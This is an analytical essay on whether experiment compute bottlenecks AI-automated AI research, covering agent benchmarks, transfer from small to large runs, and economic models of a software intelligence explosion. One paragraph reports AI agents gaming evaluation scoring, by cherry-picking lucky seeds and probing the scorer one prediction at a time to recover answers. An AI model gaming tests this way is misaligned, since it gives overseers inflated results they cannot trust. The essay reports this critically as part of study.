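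The nine-hour plateau probably does not apply to current models. In *TasteVal*, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution after 30 chip-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But later models can stall too. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, compared many agents in a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model in as few steps as possible. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had got down to 3,240 steps after a day of work and 3,232 after 3.7 days. Kimi K2.7 had also got down to 3,240 steps after a day, and it did not improve further.

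Giving one agent faster chips may not help either. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose a research question, run experiments and write a paper. When they reran Codex, a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, in eight fields with a much faster H100 chip in place of its A6000, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the main limit was poor experiment design, not lack of compute. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper in the original trials, so it may have had too few to make use of the extra speed.

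This is weak evidence about a shared budget, since a single agent had the chips to itself. AI reviewers scored the papers, so the scores don't measure how useful any discovery was. Zhang and colleagues also describe the hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another. The trials do suggest that a lab can have spare compute and still make little progress if its researchers design poor experiments. Such a lab would gain a lot from a better researcher, but might not from another copy of one it already has.

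### Did the agents' discoveries work in larger models?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tested this on a small scale with autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent repeatedly edits a training program and keeps the changes that lower the loss. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent spent about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's small language model. It tried around 700 changes, or one every four minutes, and kept about 20.

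The gains from these changes added up, and they carried over to a model with 24 layers. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand, so this is a success for small experiments. But the larger model had only twice as many layers, and an 11% saving from all 20 changes together does not show that each one helped. METR (2026) lists the result among anecdotal evidence that agents can speed up AI research.

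There was only one agent in this case, so it didn't have to share compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy wants many agents to explore different changes in parallel, like a research community. He thinks a swarm could work on any measure that takes little compute to evaluate, or that has a substitute that does, such as training a smaller network. That plan would depend on the substitute's transfer correlation. One agent had already tried 700 changes in two days, so a swarm working on the same 12-layer model would soon have to find less obvious ideas or run duplicate tests.

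A much larger search gave a smaller improvement. Prime Intellect let two agents work on the training contest described above, where they could change the optimizer, the starting weights and some other settings. The agents did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which are a little more capable than H100s. The best agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Many people had already worked to lower that record, so further gains were probably harder to find. The contest uses only one model size, so winning it doesn't test whether the changes transfer to other sizes.

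The most relevant test was less successful. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had run their agents' experiments on a strong model with 4 billion parameters, where each training run took less than two hours. They then tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production systems. The method had closed 78% of the gap on the small models, but it improved Sonnet's score by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they did not get good enough judgements from the larger model, and they did not try more elaborate ways of asking for them. The data had also changed, so model size may not be the reason for the failure.

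Some of the apparent gains in the small experiments came from exploiting the scoring. Agents could submit as many solutions as they liked, and some trained models with many random seeds and kept the luckiest one. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Adding researchers makes it more likely that a lucky result gets picked, even if nobody cheats, because the best of many noisy results looks better the more results there are. A lab with many agents therefore needs fresh test data that the agents cannot query, and enough compute to retest the winners.

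The opposite error may also have occurred. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in these experiments, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. If so, adding agents to run more tests at the same model size would only have produced more negative results.

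## Does the smallest informative experiment grow with the frontier model?

The number of automated researchers a lab can keep busy depends on how small a useful experiment can be. These experiments have to inform frontier models that keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010. A lab will be able to run far more experiments if today's small ones are still useful when frontier runs are a hundred times larger. But if the experiments have to grow too, the lab will need more and more compute to run as many as it does now.

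### A fixed amount or a fixed share

Write K_res for a lab's experiment compute, K_tra for the compute of one frontier run, and M for the compute of the smallest informative experiment, all in FLOP. The budget C from earlier sections is K_res/K_tra, and:

number of useful experiments = K_res / M

M could be a fixed amount of compute (such as 10²² FLOP), a fixed share of the frontier run's compute (such as 0.01%), or something in between. Suppose a lab's experiment budget is ten times the compute of its frontier run, and both grow fourfold each year.

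| Years from now | Frontier run, FLOP | Experiments if M is fixed at 10²² FLOP | If M grows with the square root of the frontier run | If M is always 0.01% of the frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 million | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 10²⁹ | 100 million | 3.2 million | 100,000 |

Better algorithms make it matter more whether a useful experiment requires a fixed level of skill or a fixed share of the frontier run's compute. If an experiment is useful once its model reaches a certain level of skill, an algorithm that reaches that level with half the compute lets the lab run twice as many experiments on the same chips. But if an experiment must use 0.01% of the compute of a frontier run, the same algorithm improves both the small model and the frontier model, and the number of experiments stays the same.

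The extra experiments help most when a lab can combine many winners, because its total gain then grows roughly in proportion to the number of experiments. For a lab choosing a single winner, going from 100,000 experiments to 6.4 million raises the selection gain by only about 19%.

There are reasons to expect M to be either a fixed amount of compute or a fixed share of the frontier run's compute. Some errors arise because the model in the small run is small. For example, an embedding table can distort comparisons when it makes up half of a model, but not when it makes up less than 1%. Experiments large enough to avoid such errors should stay useful as frontier models grow, so M would be a fixed amount. Other errors depend on the gap between the small run and the large one. If one method gains half a point on another with every tenfold increase in compute, a hundredfold gap adds the same error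 whether the small run uses 10²⁰ FLOP or 10²⁴. That makes M closer to a fixed share. The earlier formula for how reversals lower the transfer correlation assumes this, because it depends only on the number of tenfold increases between the two runs.

The answer may also differ between old methods and new ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may need a model about as capable as GPT-3, which was once at the frontier but now takes a tiny part of a lab's compute. M is probably fixed for work on that method. But if each new frontier model makes possible some method that no smaller model can use, experiments on the newest methods will always have to be large.

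### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to learn from AI companies' past choices how easily research labour can replace compute. In their model, the quality of algorithms A improves at the rate:

constant × A^φ × R^λ

R is research effort. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, in proportional terms. λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. Research effort combines compute with labour L:

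R = [a × K_res^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight a sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many researchers the lab adds.

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI could set off a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In their model, if σ is below 1, this can happen only if φ is above 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, it is enough that φ + λ is above 1.

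They estimated σ by assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and labour. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, the cheapest mix satisfies:

ln(K_res/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

A σ of 2 means that a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices leads a company to use about 2% more compute per worker.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

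E = x × K_res/K_tra

Here x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. It is the size of a frontier run divided by the size of the smallest informative run, so if researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000. A constant x gives the fixed-share case. If x grew in proportion to the frontier run, K_tra would cancel and E would depend only on K_res. This is the fixed-amount case, and it is the same as the compute version.

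The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The compute version gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. The frontier-experiments version gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

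### Why the estimates are so far apart

An example with invented numbers shows how one history can support both answers. Over some period, wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, and a company's staff grows fivefold. Its frontier run and its research compute both grow a thousandfold.

Compute per worker has risen 200-fold while wages have risen 20-fold relative to compute prices. The implied elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, is ln 200 / ln 20, or about 1.8. The company seems to have shifted strongly toward compute as it became cheaper relative to labor.

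The estimate changes if we count experiments instead. The company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, so each worker has a fifth as many. Each experiment uses a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The implied σ is ln 5 / ln 50, or about 0.4. Experiments per worker fell by a much smaller factor than their relative price rose, as if the company couldn't easily do without them.

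Any constant value of x gives the same result in this calculation. If x is 1,000 instead of 1, the company has a thousand times as many experiments at both the start and the end, and each costs a thousandth as much at both, so the proportional changes are identical. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ and their conditions for an explosion are therefore affected only if x changes over time, for example because AI researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs.

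The assumption about research compute matters much more. Companies rarely publish it, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1 to 3 in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is then constant by assumption. Once the equation accounts for training compute, only the change in headcount is left to explain, so the estimate can't be used to determine whether companies ran more or fewer large experiments.

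An error in the ratio affects the estimate of σ only if the ratio is wrong by a different factor from year to year. Epoch AI's estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final runs implies a ratio nearer 9 to 1, but a constant error would change only the constant in the equation. If research compute in the example had grown 100-fold instead of a thousandfold, however, both calculations would have given a σ of exactly 1. There is some evidence that the ratio does change. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Whitfill and Wu say their frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

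The compute version has problems too. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if this version were correct. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute would explain most of the variation whether or not the version were correct. A different method of calculating compute prices lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line. Limiting the data to 2020 and later gave 1.49. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The frontier-experiments estimate stayed near or below zero in all of these checks, but every check kept the 1 to 3 ratio.

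### How much unlimited labour could achieve

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson starts from the same kind of production function and asks how fast progress could become if compute stayed fixed. He gives labour and compute equal weights and sets today's amount of each to 1. With σ below 1, the speed of progress is:

speed = [½ + ½ × L^(−q)]^(−1/q), where q = (1 − σ)/σ

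As L grows without limit, L^(−q) shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2^(1/q). If σ is about 0.83, q is 0.2 and the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times today's speed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

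Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Davidson, and one for American manufacturing is 0.7. He thinks the figure for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. He argues that the ceiling makes little difference in that range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. By his own formula, though, it already makes a threefold difference when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

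The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Giving compute the remaining two-thirds of the weight would lower the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 from 32 to about 8.

Davidson rejects the lower values for several reasons. The economic studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around their more abundant input, and fast AI researchers might reorganise in days. He also finds the low ceilings implausible, because he thinks an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could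 probably speed up progress at least tenfold by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and improving every part of the software.

This last argument depends on intuition about a situation nobody has seen. Davidson calls the piece a rough research note and puts the chance of an explosion despite limited compute at 10 to 40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware.

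### Do researchers need near-frontier experiments?

Davidson also argues that the input to research is experiments rather than compute, and that labs can run more experiments on the same chips as algorithms improve. He expects a sceptic to answer that only experiments near frontier size count, say those using 1% of the lab's compute, and that their number stays fixed. He replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the lab's compute. He also argues that ten years ago the world could run far more experiments close in size to the largest runs of the time, yet algorithmic progress did not slow as that number fell.

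Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates of 3.3 times a year for the world's stock of AI chips and 4 to 5 times a year for training runs. If those rates had held for a decade, the number of near-frontier experiments would have dropped by a factor of roughly 7 to 60. The number at leading labs probably fell much less, because their own compute has recently grown about fourfold a year.

The history is good evidence against a σ near zero. If σ were that low, progress should have slowed as the number of experiments fell, unless labour was the scarcer input all along. The history is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because staff numbers at frontier labs have been growing two- to threefold a year, and more researchers could have partly made up for fewer large experiments. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from better algorithms alone, since the largest gains that Gundlach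 and colleagues found depended on growing compute.

### The slow company

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) presents a thought experiment about what would happen if a lab had much less labour. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
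| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Today's median | Today's mix | World's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most readers will expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. The post suggests that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. If losing that much labour slows a lab at least tenfold, the argument goes, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least as much. The post's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects a smaller gain has to explain why the benefits of extra labour happen to run out at today's level.

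One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced the two inputs. The post compares them to a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but would hardly benefit from a hundred times as much. Davidson's formula gives a similar result. Counting both speed and numbers, SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, SlowCorp would be 33 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 12 times faster. With a σ of 0.71, SlowCorp would be 57 times slower, but AutomatedCorp only 5 times faster. A reader can therefore accept that SlowCorp would be much slower and still doubt the 20-fold gain.

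The post replies that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without labour becoming a hard limit, so there can't be a narrow range in which compute and labour are balanced. A commenter objects that the input sceptics mean is near-frontier experiments rather than compute, and the number of those experiments has not grown in the same way. If researchers had gained all that compute but could run nothing larger than the top model of 2012, they might well have run out of people to plan so many small experiments.

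The commenter also doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced tool use or reasoning models, because GPT-2 was not capable enough to show any benefit. Another commenter, who admits to having no inside knowledge, guesses that developers usually prove a new training method within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute. That would make M at least 1% of a frontier run.

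The post's defender replies that a lab can choose to train a smaller frontier model. Suppose useful experiments take 1% of the target run and the budget equals ten such runs, which allows 1,000 experiments. If the lab aims for a run a tenth of the size, the same budget allows 10,000. The lab gains overall if the extra experiments make its algorithms more than ten times as efficient. AutomatedCorp might settle for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean giving up roughly three orders of magnitude of training compute, or a bit over four years of progress in algorithms by the defender's estimate. The sceptical commenter agrees that this could work. Needing a fixed share of the target run for each experiment therefore limits a lab less than it first appears to, if the lab is willing to build a smaller model than its compute allows.

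The defender also argues that if the strictest form of the fixed-share view were right, today's methods would be irrelevant to much larger models, yet labs still use Transformers and other designs that researchers developed at far smaller scale. These examples show that good methods can last, but because they include only methods that succeeded, they don't show how many others looked equally good in small runs and failed in larger ones.

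Another criticism is that SlowCorp's disadvantage has little to do with labour. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, but its research habits suit a lab with far fewer. If labour had always been that scarce, researchers would have automated their hyperparameter sweeps long ago and learned to finish large runs in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of labour to change its habits, so the comparison may exaggerate SlowCorp's loss more than AutomatedCorp's gain.

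### How growth models count experiments

Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute as one input to better algorithms, along with human researchers, AI capabilities and the compute that runs AI researchers. If AI capabilities and experiment compute are strong complements, each improvement in AI speeds up research less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. They call the results of Whitfill and Wu, who are two of the paper's nine authors, inconclusive.

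In their calibration of the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure experiment compute in raw terms and assume it triples each year, which amounts to the fixed-amount case. They find that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point, and think even that is probably too high.

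Counting near-frontier experiments could lower the threshold from 15% to about 5%. If their number had stayed flat while the number of researchers tripled each year, and labour accounted for a third of research spending, research effort would have grown only a third as fast. Past progress would then imply three times the return on each unit of effort. The 9% estimate describes engineers' work, so with labour at a third of spending it would raise total research effort by about 3%, still below the threshold but much closer to it. Fixed-share experiments therefore make a future bottleneck more likely, but they also imply that past research effort had a higher return, which pushes the forecast the other way.

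The share that labs need may also depend on which methods they are looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best in large models because labs kept building larger ones. A lab with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, and could test them at full size.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out experiment compute. His model has a fixed amount of compute, used only to run AI researchers. For an explosion to occur, AI must both take over new research tasks and increase its work per chip fast enough. This happens in 49% of simulations that account for uncertainty in the data. Tadepalli states that the model does not cover explosions being stopped by a shortage of experiments. If experiments were a bottleneck, the true chance would be lower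 than 49%.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it could still be small. The increase suggests that OpenAI found more AI labour worth spending compute on, but it doesn't show whether experiments were limiting what that labour could achieve.

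### Tests that would tell the two cases apart

The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the data they wanted from labs, but noted that it would be expensive. They suggested two cheaper options. The first is to use AI labour instead of human labour. The second, which is cheaper still, is to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

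The manager survey would have trouble distinguishing most values of σ, because doubling one input is too small a change. With equal weights, Davidson's formula gives these speeds:

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |

No manager could reliably tell a 40% speed-up from a 47% one. A hundredfold change would easily separate the possibilities, and AI researchers make such a change practical for the first time.

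In a related experiment, METR had an agent speed up the training of a small language model and tracked progress against total spending on the agent and its chips. The agent found cheap improvements at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars, whereas human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that more AI labour soon stops helping. But the curve comes from a single run. It also combines spending on thinking with spending on experiments, so it cannot show which of the two stopped producing improvements.

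To find out whether M grows, researchers would have to repeat a transfer test with targets of different sizes, because even a good estimate of σ at one frontier size would not show this. They could rank the 25 datasets from *DataDecide* using proxy runs of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, then train targets of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each dataset. If M is a fixed amount, the 10¹⁹ runs should predict the larger targets about as well as the smaller ones. If only the ratio of proxy to target compute matters, the 10¹⁹ runs should predict the larger targets less well, and the 10²⁰ runs should predict the larger targets as well as the 10¹⁹ runs predict the smaller ones. With three seeds for every run, the test would cost about $1.9 million at the chip prices and efficiency used earlier. The same design could compare optimizers or reinforcement learning recipes, where the answer might differ.

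A lab could use its own records to find the largest experiment it ran before adopting each change to its frontier models, then see whether that size has stayed constant in FLOP or as a share of the frontier run. It would also need to check that smaller experiments would have given the wrong answer, since researchers may run larger ones simply because they have the compute.

Spending figures can't replace those records. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax, and a larger share of it went to work outside final runs. Epoch AI notes that companies such as MiniMax still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from what the leaders have released. OpenAI's extra spending would make equal sense if its experiments had to be larger to inform a larger model or if it ran many more experiments of the same size.
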